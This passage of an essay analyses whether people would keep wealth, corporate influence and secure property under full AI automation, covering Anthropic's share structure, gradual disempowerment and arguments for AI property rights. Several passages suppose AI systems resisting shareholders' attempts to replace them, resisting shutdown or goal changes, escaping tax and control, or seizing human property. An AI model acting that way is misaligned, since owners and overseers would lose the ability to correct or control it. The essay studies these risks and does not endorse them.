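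Trammell and Patel apply the Kelly rule to the whole economy. If everyone saves at the same rate and can make the same investments, and some people invest roughly as the rule prescribes, those people will almost certainly end up owning nearly everything. When saving rates and starting wealth also differ, they conclude that the long-run owners would be those who start out richest, save the most, take about as much risk as the rule prescribes, and bind themselves and their heirs to keep doing so.

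The advice for anyone who starts with less and wants a noticeable part of the total is to take unusually large risks. They will probably go bust, but they have no other way to catch up. This would be bad advice for someone who only wants enough to live on and could not go back to work after losing their money.

The mathematical result holds as time goes to infinity, so it does not show whether the concentration would take fifty years or five thousand. It also leaves out taxes on large fortunes, which Trammell and Patel recommend to prevent such concentration.

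### Whether AI systems would own anything

In the historical data, most of the wealth share that owners lost went to other people. When a founder joined the Forbes list or a new company diluted old shareholders, humans still held 100% of wealth. The human share can fall only if AI systems become owners in their own right.

Mowshowitz objects that Trammell and Patel tacitly assume humans would remain the main owners. He finds it odd that they discuss charitable trusts as future owners but not AI systems. An AI system instructed to seek the highest return could reinvest nearly everything and apply the Kelly rule exactly. Trammell and Patel also say that AI systems may be much easier to bind to a policy than people. If the law lets AI systems own capital, Mowshowitz expects them to end up with all of it. He also agrees with Jan Kulveit, lead author of *Gradual Disempowerment*, who objects that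 humans' share of capital would go to zero.

An AI system can be good at investing without owning what it earns. A trading program's profits, for example, belong to whoever runs it. *How to Count AIs* (2026) considers companies that AI systems run and people own. Successful ones would accumulate resources, which could make wealth very unequal. But the human owner would have no natural reason to let the AI system spend the company's assets on aims the owner didn't share. The company's growing fortune would still count as human wealth, at least on paper.

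A reader made a similar reply under Millidge's essay. Suppose developers learn to build AI systems that work faithfully for their owners and perform as well as independent ones. If people owned 95% of the capital, their AI systems would found and run about 95% of the new companies, and the profits would go to the human owners. In the comparison with the aristocracy, it would be as if the landowners had employed most of the industrialists, who all worked to make the landowners richer. New companies would barely change humans' combined share of the capital, though they could still change which humans were rich.

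The reply shows that leakage to AI systems is not inevitable, but only if faithful systems perform as well as independent ones. Suppose independent AI systems begin with 1% of all capital and earn 30% a year, while everyone else earns 28%, and nobody spends anything. The independent systems would own half of all capital after about 300 years, or after 64 years if everyone else earned 21%.

A gap that large could come from taxation alone, since a 30% tax on a 30% return leaves 21%. *Autonomous AI and Ownership Rules* (2026) describes how some AI systems might escape tax. An automated newsletter could keep earning money without managers, and anonymous payments could hide who receives it. The economist Tyler Cowen points out that AI agents can create further agents without instructions, and suggests that nobody owns the new ones. If these agents' work went untaxed, they would have an advantage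 over people and over AI systems whose owners pay tax, and more of them would appear.

Millidge sees little commercial reason to build fully independent AI systems, because ones that follow instructions are more useful to whoever pays for them. He expects independent systems to come from mistakes, from hostile people, or from companies gradually giving their systems more freedom. His forecast therefore depends on governments failing to stop independent systems that most investors would have no reason to want.

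Independent AI systems might also keep less of what they produce than industrialists did. Millidge explains that landlords could take nearly everything their tenants produced because there were many potential tenants and few landowners, whereas industrialists could keep more because few people knew how to build a factory. A capable AI system would be easy to copy, so thousands of copies could compete for the same chips and sites. Like the tenants, they would lose most of their profits to the owners. An independent system would keep more if it had knowledge that its competitors could not copy.

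### What happened to the landed aristocracy

Britain's landowners did decline economically, but the timing doesn't fit Millidge's argument well. Farm prices collapsed from the 1870s. According to the historian F. M. L. Thompson, many landowners' farm incomes fell steeply in the 15 or 20 years after 1878, some by as much as half. By the 1920s, land yielded about 3% a year, while stocks and bonds yielded 7% or 8%. About a quarter of England's land changed hands between 1917 and 1921. This is what one would expect if new kinds of capital had displaced the old.

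Bond and Morton's *A reconsideration of the economic decline of the British aristocracy 1858–2018* used probate records, which give the value of what people leave when they die, and reached a different conclusion. It found that the wealth of hereditary peers, who hold inherited titles such as duke and earl, began to decline only after the First World War, decades after farm prices fell, and did not follow the price of farmland. In today's money, peers' average wealth was more than £20 million early in the twentieth century, about £5 million after the Second World War, and nearly £15 million in the decade after the 2008 financial crisis, according to The Conversation's *The British aristocracy*.

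Britain had been industrialising for more than a century before this decline began. The economic historian Peter Lindert found that titled families and merchants pulled further ahead of the middle class during the Industrial Revolution. When peers did lose wealth, so did other rich people. According to *Where Is the Middle Class?*, the richest 1% in England owned 73% of all wealth in the 1890s and 20% a century later. This group included the heirs of industrialists.

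Taxes probably explain more of the fall. The top rate of inheritance tax rose from 8% in 1894 to 65% in 1941, and later reached 80%. Piketty argues that in the decades after the war, the economy created new wealth faster than old wealth grew after tax, which would make r − c − G negative for most old fortunes. Part of the decline may not be real, because high taxes gave families a reason to give wealth away early or hide it. Bond and Morton think avoidance explains much of the link between inheritance taxes and the falling values in the records.

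Bond and Morton's probate figures, however, leave out land in family settlements, the legal arrangements that kept estates intact for the next heir, and most of the great estates were in settlements. Bond and Morton argue that income from this land would still show up in the heirs' personal wealth. But figures that exclude most of the land are a weak test of whether falling land values hurt landowners.

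Other readers of Millidge's essay objected that the heirs of Europe's nobility are still very rich. This is true of many in Britain, where the average peer remains in the richest 1%. In 1980, about half of large landowners there still had all or much of the core estate their families had owned a century earlier. But the British economy grew more than sixfold over the twentieth century, so an average fortune that fell from £20 million to £15 million shrank by almost nine tenths relative to the economy.

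Peers are also an unusually favourable sample. Governments kept creating hereditary peers until the 1960s, including some industrialists, so the average includes fortunes from the new economy. The peerage was also always tiny, with 168 peers in England in 1707, while eighteenth-century Europe had perhaps 3 to 4 million nobles, about 2% of its population. Many of those noble families owned far less to begin with, so the fortunes of British dukes are a poor guide to how they fared.

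Peers were Britain's ruling class until the start of the twentieth century, largely because they controlled the House of Lords. Most of them are still wealthy, but they no longer dominate Parliament.

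## How much influence ownership would give

An ordinary share gives its owner a claim on a company's profits and a vote on some of its decisions. Companies can separate the two, and the leading AI developers have done so. A saver could therefore earn a growing income from AI without any say in what AI companies build or how quickly.

### What shareholders can decide

Shareholders elect a company's directors rather than run it themselves. The directors appoint the chief executive and supervise the managers. Shareholders also vote on a few large changes, such as a merger, and can sue directors who break their legal duties. A shareholder who dislikes the company's direction can sell their shares. Shareholders' income from the company also depends on the directors, who decide whether to pay a dividend.

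Most small owners have little reason to use these rights. Suppose someone owns $10,000 of shares in a company worth $1 trillion, and better directors would raise its value by 1%. The owners as a group would gain $10 billion, but this one would gain only $100. Finding out which candidates are better could take days, and one hundred-millionth of the votes would almost never change the result. Each owner does better by leaving the work to others, so hardly anyone does it. Managers also know far more about the company than its owners do.

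People who save through an index fund usually leave the voting to the fund's manager, who also has little to gain from close supervision. If the fund owned 5% of the same company, the better directors would add $500 million to its savers' wealth. At an annual fee of 0.05%, the manager would collect an extra $250,000 a year. Rival funds that hold the same shares would gain just as much without doing any work.

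Shareholders sometimes overrule managers. In 2021 the investment firm Engine No. 1 owned about 0.02% of the oil company ExxonMobil and persuaded other shareholders to elect three of its candidates to the board. It succeeded because several large funds supported it and every ExxonMobil share carries the same vote.

### When AI systems run the company

Millidge expects people to lose control of companies before they lose most of their share of the wealth. He argues that investors today can do little more than stop the worst abuses by managers. AI managers would know more than the owners, decide faster and coordinate more easily with one another, often in new industries that few investors understood. AI systems could therefore end up making the important decisions while people still legally owned everything.

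Owners might agree to this because supervision costs money. Kulveit and colleagues argue that companies with strict human oversight would lose out to rivals that gave AI systems more authority. Suppose an AI system makes 1,000 purchasing decisions a day and a person can check 20. The company would need 50 people to check them all, and every decision would have to wait for review. An owner who wanted the highest return would probably check a small sample and trust the system with the rest.

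But owners could use AI too. The reader of Millidge's essay who thought faithful AI systems could protect humans' share of wealth added that, with their help, people would no longer know less than the systems they had to supervise. An AI adviser might study a company's accounts for a dollar, making the study worthwhile even for someone with $10,000 at stake. Advisers could also coordinate their clients' votes. A million savers with $10,000 each would own 1% of the trillion-dollar company, fifty times the fraction of ExxonMobil that Engine No. 1 owned.

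This could solve much of the problem of scattered owners, but an adviser can only use the information available to it. Ellen Aprill, a tax law scholar, told Stokel-Walker (2026), in *As Anthropic Goes Public*, that "it's really hard to know how well a company is governed" because companies don't have to publish much. Fund managers would also have to pass their votes on to savers, and some savers would rely on an adviser built by the company whose managers they wanted to check. Even excellent advice would be of little use to shareholders who don't have enough votes to win.

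### What buyers of Anthropic's shares received

Anthropic went public in November 2026 with what it calls a "novel" structure. It priced 980 million shares at $83 each (Anthropic, 2026), and the banks that arranged the sale used an option to buy another 147 million. When the sale closed, Anthropic (2026) reported selling a total of 1.127 billion shares for about $93.5 billion.

Individuals received about 15% of the shares in the offering, according to Yicai's *Anthropic IPO中约15%股份售予散户投资者* (2026). That would be 147 million of the original 980 million shares, worth $12.2 billion, or a little over 1% of the company. Individuals could buy only Class A shares, one of the five classes described in Anthropic's prospectus, *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026).

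| Class | Main holders | Votes | Claim on profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, founders and other investors | One per share, but never more than 49.9% in total | Yes |
| N | Business partners such as Google and Amazon | None, except where the law requires them | Yes |
| F | A company that the seven founders own | 50.1% on general matters | No |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects a majority of the directors | No |
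| E | Employees other than the founders | Only on certain limited matters | No |

The single Class F share always carries 50.1% of the vote, however many other shares Anthropic issues, so it would win even if all the Class A votes went against it. Anthropic warns in the prospectus that Class A holders "generally will not be able to affect the outcome" of a shareholder vote.

The public's votes can matter if the founders disagree. If most of the founders cannot agree on how to use the Class F share, its votes are split in the same proportions as the public's Class A votes (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*). The Class F share disappears once the group has had fewer than three founders for 90 days.

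Each founder also owns about 240 million Class A shares. At the price on December 3, the seven founders' shares were together worth about $200 billion, or 13% of the company. The founders have pledged to give away 80% of their stakes. That would leave them with less than 3% of the company, but the Class F share would still carry 50.1% of the vote.

The trust, however, elects four of the seven directors, and the founders' votes decide the other three. The trust has five seats for people with no financial stake in Anthropic, and one was empty when the company filed its prospectus. Its chair is Neil "Buddy" Shah, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative, and another member is Ben Bernanke, the former chairman of the Federal Reserve. If the Class F share disappeared, Class A holders could elect three directors, but the trust would still elect the majority.

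In September, Business Standard's *Anthropic seeks 50.1% voting control for co-founders ahead of IPO* (2026) reported plans to give employees tie-breaking votes on some issues. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. He expects the founders to largely run Anthropic until enough of them leave, and the trust to run it after that. He also expects no dividends, so for now shareholders could get cash only by selling their shares.

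Anthropic's suppliers accepted even less voting power than the public. Seven companies, including Nvidia, Google and Microsoft, bought 313 million Class N shares for about $26 billion. But unlike small savers, they can influence Anthropic in other ways, because it needs their chips and computing.

### Why a company might limit its investors' control

Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people affected by the company's conduct, and its stated purpose of developing AI responsibly "for the long-term benefit of humanity". Anthropic says in the prospectus that it created the trust to help maintain this balance.

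The extra votes for Anthropic's founders are meant to protect them from outside shareholders, according to The Information's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO*. Without those votes, their stakes would have given them only a limited say after the listing, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic is preparing supervoting shares for its founders before the IPO*.

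There is good economic reason to worry about shareholder pressure, because shareholders can lose no more than the value of their shares, however much damage the company does. Suppose that delaying a new model would cost the company $20 billion, while releasing it now would carry a 1% chance of an accident that did $5 trillion of damage. The expected damage is $50 billion, so society would be better off waiting. But the company's shares were worth $1.58 trillion on December 3, so the shareholders' expected loss from an accident is at most $16 billion, and they would gain from an immediate release.

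The conflict is smaller for someone who owns a little of every company, since an accident that large would also hurt the rest of their portfolio. It is greatest for people who own nothing and would still suffer the damage. So giving shareholders more power would not necessarily give humanity as a whole more influence over AI.

Critics object that the structure gives a few people authority that nobody else can easily check. García Villarejo (2026), in *Los siete fundadores de Anthropic también pueden equivocarse juntos* ("Anthropic's seven founders can also be wrong together"), argues that the founders think so much alike that they may not provide the checks investors expect. The founders also helped choose the first trustees, which raises doubts about the trust's independence. In an interview with Stokel-Walker, law scholar Kevin Frazier called the arrangement "a gamble of sorts on the character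 of those individuals". Frazier also found no explicit rule giving the board the final say on whether to release a dangerous model.

The legal duty to balance interests is hard for outsiders to enforce. Under the law of Delaware, where Anthropic is incorporated, only shareholders can sue over the balance. Those suing must together own at least 2% of the shares or, at a listed company, $2 million worth if that is less. At the December 3 price, $2 million worth is about 16,500 shares. Customers and people who lose their jobs to AI cannot sue over the balance unless they also own shares.

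Investors may not lose income by giving up control. Lichtenberg cites data compiled by the finance professor Jay Ritter on US technology companies that have gone public since 1980. Those with more than one class of shares beat comparable stocks by about 19 percentage points over their first three years, while those with a single class trailed by 2.4 points. This does not mean that weak shareholders make companies more profitable, because founders of the most promising companies can demand more control when investors are keen to buy.

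Such structures have also become much more common. In 2025, 41% of companies that went public in the United States had more than one class of shares, compared with about 10% over the previous 45 years. Before Anthropic's listing, Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) suggested that some investors might pay less for its shares because of its public benefit duties. The price still rose from $83 to $121 in two weeks, though nobody knows what the shares would have sold for with ordinary votes and duties.

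### How OpenAI compares

OpenAI gives its investors even less say over the board. The OpenAI Foundation, a non-profit, owns 26% of the business but appoints and removes all of the company's directors. A committee of the foundation can stop the release of a model even if it meets the company's own safety thresholds, although the chief executive or a delegate normally decides. Many of the foundation's directors also sit on the company's board, and Aprill worries that the prospect of profit could sway them.

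The formal right to decide may also give less influence than it seems to. In November 2023 OpenAI's board fired the chief executive, Sam Altman, who returned four days later after a revolt by employees and heavy pressure from investors. Most of the directors who had removed him then left. Neither the employees nor the investors could elect the board, but OpenAI needed the employees' work and the investors' money.

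Under full automation, employees would lose that kind of power. Investors would keep theirs as long as companies needed new money. Mowshowitz estimates that before its listing, Anthropic had raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion of it, far less than it had promised to spend on computing. A company with such large plans has to keep investors or customers willing to pay for them. If it could fund its growth from its own profits, shareholders who disliked its plans would have much less influence.

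### Why markets serve people

People also influence companies by buying things. In January 2025, Kulveit and colleagues argued that markets serve people fairly well because people do most of the work and most of the buying. They put consumer spending at about 70% of US output and labour's share of income at around 60%. A café sells coffee to someone who can pay for it, usually with money earned by doing work that somebody else values. This happens without anyone having to plan the economy around human needs.

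People also use markets to influence companies deliberately. They boycott products, go on strike, refuse to work in certain industries and donate to causes. Full automation would make strikes and refusals to work useless, because machines could take over the jobs. Boycotts and donations would still work for people with an income from property, but would matter less if human spending became a small part of the economy.

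The table shows how this could happen. Total output starts at 100 and grows by 30% a year, while human spending starts at 70 and grows by 10% a year.

| Years from now | Total output | Human spending | Human spending as a share of output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 70 | 70% |
| 5 | 371 | 113 | 30% |
| 10 | 1,379 | 182 | 13% |
| 20 | 19,005 | 471 | 2.5% |

After 20 years, people buy nearly seven times as much as today, but if they boycotted everything, companies would lose only 2.5% of their sales on average. The rest of the output might consist of chips, power stations and robots that companies sell to one another.

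Kulveit and colleagues call this relative disempowerment, where people would be richer but have a shrinking share of economic influence. Growth and living standards could look excellent throughout, but Kulveit and colleagues still regard it as an enormous loss because humanity could no longer direct most of the economy's resources towards goals it had chosen.

### When people could no longer get what they need

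Absolute disempowerment, in which people struggle to meet even basic needs, would be worse. Higher prices for land and energy could cause it. Kulveit and colleagues also describe how companies might find business with AI systems so much more profitable that they stop maintaining the supply chains people depend on. Some necessities might then become impossible to buy, even if entertainment were almost free.

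The neglect that Kulveit and colleagues fear would require human spending to fall in absolute terms, or the cost of serving people to rise faster than their incomes. A small share of total demand would not be enough. A baker needs customers who spend more than the bread costs to make, whether bread is 5% of the economy or 0.05%. In the table, human spending grows every year, so companies that serve people would have more money to compete for.

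Shared infrastructure is more vulnerable. A port that earned 97% of its income from robot parts might rebuild its docks for machines and stop handling food. Food importers would then have to pay for a port of their own. They could afford one if people had become seven times as rich, but people on fixed incomes might be unable to afford the higher food prices.

Kulveit and colleagues add that markets might become too fast and complex for people to take part in meaningfully. They compare these people to cattle on an industrial farm, which depend for food and shelter on systems they neither understand nor influence. Unlike cattle, owners would have legal claims on the companies that provided for them, but those claims would protect owners only if somebody could still understand and enforce them.

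### Owners who save instead of spending

Human spending can understate human influence, because owners also decide what to produce when they save. Someone who forgoes a boat to invest in a robot factory is choosing future production. In the table, the 97.5% of output that people don't buy after 20 years could all be investment that human owners wanted, perhaps to make their grandchildren even richer.

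If owners decided to consume more, a small shift in output would greatly improve their lives. Redirecting 1% of output to human consumption in year 20 would raise that consumption from 471 to 661, an increase of 40%. The shift would not be immediate, but companies could build fewer data centres and more houses the following year. As long as owners can order such a change, they do not lose influence merely because human consumption falls as a share of spending.

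Owning shares would give people influence only if companies had to obey their shareholders. Suppose people own all the shares in a company that reinvests every dollar in more machines. If shareholders can elect directors who will pay dividends, they can turn the machines' output into things they want. If founders or AI managers control the board, shareholders can only sell, which transfers the shares to someone else without changing what the company builds.

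Mass selling would lower the share price, making it harder for the company to raise money by issuing new shares. A company that funded its growth from profits could ignore the lower price. It could keep growing forever, making its owners richer on paper without ever providing them with goods they could use, such as food or housing. The economy would also gradually serve human wishes less if AI systems came to own a growing part of the capital and invested it for their own purposes.

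Even if companies obeyed their owners perfectly, the richest households would have the most influence because they own most of the shares. People without property could influence investment only through politics or the choices of richer people.

### Owners who do not work today

Millions of people already live on pensions, rents or dividends, and some of them have considerable influence, though it doesn't always come from what they own. Since the early 2010s, British governments have raised the state pension almost every year by the highest of inflation, earnings growth and 2.5%. Pensioners got these increases because they vote in large numbers, and even those who own no shares receive them.

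Wealthy families can keep control of a company for generations even if most members don't work there. Lichtenberg compares Anthropic's structure to that of the New York Times, where the family that has controlled the newspaper since 1896 holds special shares that elect most of the board. An ordinary retiree with the same amount of money in an index fund has no comparable power. But families can lose their power even if they stay rich, as Britain's peers found.

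Pensioners today also benefit from living among workers. They buy much the same bread, medicine and electricity as working families, so companies would supply these things even if pensioners had no influence. Under full automation, nearly everyone would be in the pensioners' position, and companies would no longer have to meet the needs of a large working population.

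## Whether human property would still be respected

A deed to a house is worth something because courts will uphold it, police will enforce the courts' decisions, and most people would leave the house alone anyway. People do all of this now, but under full automation, AI systems might guard the buildings, keep the property registers and run most companies. Human owners would then depend on those systems, and on whoever commanded them, to keep honouring their claims.

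### People as retirees

In *Prefer Law to Values*, a 2009 post on his blog Overcoming Bias, the economist Robin Hanson argues that people should care more about whether robots obey the law than about what robots value. He asks readers to imagine having to leave their country and choose another. He expects that most would want to sell their skills, buy good things cheaply and be safe from theft and violence. Few would choose a place because its inhabitants were weak or stupid, or because they gave the right answers in a survey of values. Someone choosing a place to retire would care less about selling skills, but would still want low prices and safety.

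Hanson thinks people will be like retirees once robots are vastly more capable than humans. With little work to offer, people would mainly need robots to respect their property, and the income from it should then buy a comfortable life in a very rich world. This depends on robots using the same law with people as they use among themselves. In his Overcoming Bias post *Seek Peace, Not Values*, he adds that trade, contracts and treaties already keep the peace between people who look, talk and act differently. Robots would only need to be similar enough to people to use the same methods.

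It is less clear why robots would keep to the bargain. *Might law save us from uncaring AI*, a response to Hanson, starts from the condition under which a powerful AI system would gain by taking someone's property:

V − C > H

An AI company gains by seizing property only if the property is worth more than the cost of taking it plus the value of what the owner would produce with it. Suppose a workshop is worth $100,000 to the company, seizing it would cost $50,000, and the owner uses it to make parts worth $60,000 to the company. Seizing the workshop would gain the company $50,000 but lose it $60,000 in parts, so it does better by leaving the owner alone. If machines can do the owner's work, the company loses nothing by removing the owner and gains the full $50,000. Under full automation, the safety of human property therefore depends almost entirely on how much it would cost to seize.

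In a follow-up post on Overcoming Bias, *Let’s Not Kill All The Lawyers*, Hanson explains why younger people don't rob or kill today's retirees, though they could. Coordinating an attack would be difficult, and one success would make the next attack on a small group easier, so everyone would have more to fear. Retirees also live among the people who would have to attack them, so they would hear about the plan early, and their friends and relatives would resist it. Hanson expects similar protection for people if robots gain power gradually and stay well integrated into human society.

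Retirees are protected today partly because most younger people expect to grow old, which the comparison leaves out. Robots do not expect to become human, so they would need a different reason to care what happens to people.

### Why AI systems might fear being next

*The case for AI property rights*, by Guive Assadi, argues that AI systems should hold property and that this would give them a reason to respect human property. In his view, they would depend on the same property system as people, and if people lost their property, AI systems would fear losing their own next. Assadi is chief of staff at Mechanize, so his view is not independent of the one in *Life after work*.

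He would give these rights to AI systems whose goals persist from one situation to another. He did not think the models of early 2026 had such goals. A system with these rights could refuse work, demand wages and own shares, land or bonds. People could own anything except the AI systems themselves.

Assadi's proposal would change what a share in an AI developer is worth. Today the developer owns its models and keeps what they earn. Under the proposal, it would get only what the models agreed to hand over or the law made them pay. In *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights*, a February 2026 interview on the AXRP podcast, he suggests that developers could train models to give up their wages willingly, or could own part of each model's earnings. He also expects AI systems to control most property eventually, whatever people do, because they will earn more than people and invest it. So his plan,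 if it worked, would protect what people own but would not stop their share of total wealth from shrinking.

To show why AI systems would depend on secure property, Assadi asks why the other 49 American states don't divide up Alaska's wealth of roughly $1 trillion. They could change the constitution and would easily win a war. But each American outside Alaska would gain only about $3,000, and everyone would have to wonder which state was next. People who expect to lose what they build stop working and investing. After the Bolsheviks seized land and factories in Russia, industrial output fell by 80%, the grain harvest by 40%, and the combined population of Moscow and Petrograd by nearly 60%.

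Russia was also fighting a civil war at the time, and the Bolsheviks were taking property from people whose work the country needed. Peasants grew less grain because they expected the state to take it. If people no longer produced anything, seizing their property would not reduce production in this way. It would damage the economy only if AI systems saw what had happened and responded by investing less.

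Daniel Filan, who conducted the AXRP interview, objected that AI systems could distinguish owners who still do useful work from owners who don't. Assadi replied that every AI system can expect newer ones to replace it, and will want to keep its savings when that happens. A rule that took property from owners who no longer do useful work would threaten all of them. Even a system that no successor could replace might not take such owners' property, because less capable systems could go on strike or demand higher pay.

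The more AI systems could gain by seizing human property, the greater the risk needed to deter them. Suppose a group of AI systems could take all human property, but doing so would raise the chance that the group later lost everything. If human property equals a fraction g of the group's own wealth, the seizure lowers the group's expected wealth once the added risk exceeds g/(1 + g).

| Human property, relative to the group's wealth | Added risk that would deter the group |
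|---|---|
| 50% | 33% |
| 10% | 9% |
| 1% | 1% |
| 0.1% | 0.1% |

By this reasoning, people's property would become safer as their share of wealth shrank, because there would be less to gain by taking it. Hanson similarly says that robbing a group is worthwhile only if the group is large. But the added risk could shrink too, because if AI systems came to see people as a special case, they would have little reason to expect that other owners would be robbed next.

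### When the fear would not work

No one could threaten a single AI system that was stronger than everyone else combined. Assadi accepts that his argument fails in this case, which could arise if AI systems improved their own software very quickly. Whether they could depends on r, the number of times software efficiency doubles each time total research effort doubles. If r is 2, doubling total research effort makes software four times as efficient, and that software can do the next round of research faster. If r is 0.5, researchers must quadruple their total effort to make software twice as efficient, so progress slows down.

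Assadi thinks there is about an even chance that r has been above 1 for recent AI. But he puts the chance of runaway improvement at only 5–10%, because developers could not build many more chips or collect much new data in so short a time. He also expected a gradual transition because the best models still struggled to shop online. AI agents now do that for their users, so this part of his evidence has weakened.

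AI systems might also stop needing general property rights if they could make perfectly reliable promises to one another, because they could then agree to take property only from humans. Assadi doubts that they could make such promises, since even rational parties hide information from one another and struggle to commit to future actions. They could build a "treaty bot", an AI system that enforces an agreement, but one party might hide a back door in it.

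AI systems might be able to exclude people without coordinating perfectly, as long as they coordinate much better than people do. Assadi answers that Amazon is far better organised than a man selling ice cream on a beach, yet it doesn't take his property. But Amazon probably refrains because a much stronger state would make it return whatever it took, not because it fears that its own property would be taken next. The example shows that a powerful, shared enforcer protects weak owners, but not that AI systems would maintain one for people's benefit.

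The simplest alternative would be property rights for AI systems only. Assadi thinks the division between people and AI systems is unlikely to matter if the two work together in many mixed groups. It would matter more if people denied AI systems any rights, and he points out that slave revolts have often led to massacres of free people.

Filan also warned that one violation could start a chain reaction. Suppose each AI system has a 0.5% chance of seizing human property at some point, and the chances are independent. The chance that at least one does so is 39% with 100 systems and 92% with 500. After the first seizure, the others would have less reason to hold back. Assadi called this somewhat concerning, but said AI systems might police one another to protect the property system.

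Assadi puts the risk of a catastrophe such as human extinction or enslavement at 5–10% if people follow his advice, and perhaps twice that if they don't. He also expects wars and revolutions to continue and some people to lose property in them, so an individual owner's risk of losing property would be higher.

### Conquered peoples and farm animals

The historical case that worries Assadi most is Tasmania. Rising seas cut the island off from mainland Australia about 12,000 years ago, and its people lost some of their technology, though how much is disputed. When the British arrived around 1800, the two groups shared no legal system, and Assadi says that the Tasmanians had no government that could negotiate. Settlers killed many of them and took their land. The colonial authorities moved most of the survivors to Flinders Island, where many died. (Aboriginal Tasmanians today trace their descent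 to the few who survived.)

Assadi answers that the British were far ahead of the Tasmanians in technology and had never shared a property system with them. AI systems might eventually be just as far ahead of people, but he expects humans and AI systems to have shared a legal system for a long time by then.

A shared legal system did not protect the Cherokee's land, however. They had treaties with the United States, took up modern farming and adopted an American-style government. In 1832 the Supreme Court ruled that Georgia's laws had no force on their land. A few years later the federal government forced them west anyway. Assadi argues that this policy was irrational, because it made other tribes less willing to negotiate and worsened costly wars. Even if he is right, owners still need protection from neighbours who act irrationally.

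Partial seizures can even be rational. Thomas Jefferson's earlier policy was to teach tribes modern farming, so that they would need perhaps a tenth of their land, and then to press them to give up the rest. Assadi considers this plan economically rational, though not necessarily just. Someone who lost nine tenths of $1.33 million in shares would have $133,000 left. That would still pay about $40,000 a year at a 30% return, but only $6,650 at 5%.

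Assadi also argues that conquerors rarely take everything. Aztec royals became Spanish nobles, and some Indian princes kept their lands throughout British rule. The Mongols reportedly planned to kill the people of northern China and turn their fields into pasture, until an adviser, Yelü Chucai, persuaded them to collect taxes instead. But the Mongols spared the farmers because they could tax them, and Spain and Britain kept local rulers because they made conquered people easier to govern. People who neither worked nor governed would not be useful in these ways, so these cases are less reassuring for them.

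Humans respect one another's property but take what they want from animals. Assadi says this is because animals cannot understand a trade. On this view, people might pay ants to clean pipes if they could make ants an offer, and AI systems can make offers to people. Filan replies that a pig does seem to understand that it doesn't want to die, but people kill it anyway, and the thought that AI systems might one day treat people the same way doesn't deter them.

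Assadi answered that pigs don't follow a rule against killing either, so people have no mutual agreement with them to break. Assadi also argued that most people have never thought about being replaced by something more capable, whereas AI systems will know that successors are coming. But Filan's impression is that even most people who work on AI risk eat meat. This is anecdotal, but it suggests that knowing about one's successors may not be enough to change how one treats the weak.

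### Whether trade would keep the peace

People could also protect their property by making AI systems better off inside the human economy than outside it. Patel argues for this in the first post of the series *Classical Liberal AGI*. He compares AI systems to working taxpayers and people to pensioners. Roughly a fifth of a six-figure American salary goes to old people, most of them strangers to the taxpayer. Taxpayers accept this because leaving the country or becoming an outlaw would be worse, but they might leave if the tax rate were 99%.

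Patel thinks people start in a strong position to make such a deal, because they own nearly all the computing power, factories and other capital. An AI-run company would grow faster by leasing car factories from people than by trying to build its own civilisation in a desert. He also warns that if large democracies make AI too hard to use, growth could move to places with few taxes or controls, and would be hard to bring back.

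Suppose an AI company can earn $100 inside the human economy and $60 outside it. It would stay if a 20% tax left it with $80, but not if a 50% tax left it with $50. The amount it could earn outside would rise as AI systems built their own factories. At $95, any tax above 5% would make leaving worthwhile. Unless people could deter companies from leaving in some other way, this arrangement would fund less and less public support for people without property, even if it worked well at first.

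Salib and Goldstein, in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, argue that contracts could make conflict between humans and AI systems less likely. Under current law, an AI system is the property of its developer, which can shut it down or change its goals. A system with goals that differ from its developer's therefore has reason to resist, and the developer has reason to act first. They model this as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does, although both would be better off at peace.

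Suppose peace is worth 8 to each side and open conflict is worth 3. A surprise attack is worth 10 to the attacker and leaves the victim with nothing. Each side then does better by attacking whatever the other does, since it gets 10 instead of 8 if the other is peaceful and 3 instead of 0 if the other attacks. Now suppose contracts let the two sides trade, and trade is worth another 5 to each. Peace is then worth 13, so neither side gains by attacking a peaceful partner. But each would still attack if it expected the other to, so trade makes peace possible but doesn't guarantee it.

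Salib and Goldstein propose that humans and AI systems make billions of ordinary deals, such as computing power in exchange for a cancer treatment. They do not rely on a single contract in which each side promises not to destroy the other, because a side that had been destroyed could not sue. To make ordinary deals, AI systems would need the rights to make contracts, own property and sue for harm, which companies already have. Fines could then deter AI systems, because they would have property to lose.

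In their argument, much of the gain from trade comes from human work, which they expect to keep some value for longer than many people think. They rely partly on comparative advantage, but, as in Restrepo's model, an AI company would pay a person no more than the cost of the computing needed to do the same job.

People who only own things have less to offer. Suppose a site is worth $100 a year to an AI company and the owner charges $30 in rent. The company gains $70 a year by renting the site and would gain $100 minus the cost of seizure by taking it, so it has reason to keep paying only if seizure would cost more than $30 a year. Raising the rent would make the owner richer but would also give the company more reason to seize the site. Assadi's argument doesn't rely on human work, but it depends instead on AI systems fearing one another.

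### Whether the law itself would survive

Economic models of full automation often take secure property as given. Mowshowitz complains that people who make such arguments often don't state their key assumptions, or don't realise they are making them. Much property today is an entry in a database that a government or company maintains. The entry gives its owner control only if somebody with enough power is willing to act on it.

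If shareholders voted to replace an AI system that ran their company and controlled its accounts, computers and guards, the system could refuse to give up control. The shareholders would need a court to order its removal, and the court would need police who could overpower it. Even a human chief executive can be hard to remove, as OpenAI's board found in 2023.

AI systems could also develop strong property rights that didn't include people. Sceptics compare human deeds to the scent marks dogs leave around their territory. People ignore these marks even while they respect their neighbours' fences. Assadi would reply that people and AI systems, unlike people and dogs, would start with a shared property system. They disagree about whether AI systems would have reason to keep that system once they could build a better one for themselves.

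In Stratechery's *AI and the Human Condition*, a reply to Trammell and Patel, the technology analyst Ben Thompson doubts that AI could do everything while people still controlled it under the property laws of 2025. He thinks it more realistic that such AI would escape human control. If it remained under control and brought abundance, he expects that people would change their ideas about property considerably.

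Either change could leave today's shareholders without the income they were counting on, though in the second case they might not need it. Thompson asks whether it matters who owns the robots if everyone has every material thing they want. Ownership would still matter for things robots can't reproduce, such as a house by the sea, and to anyone who didn't trust whoever distributed the goods.

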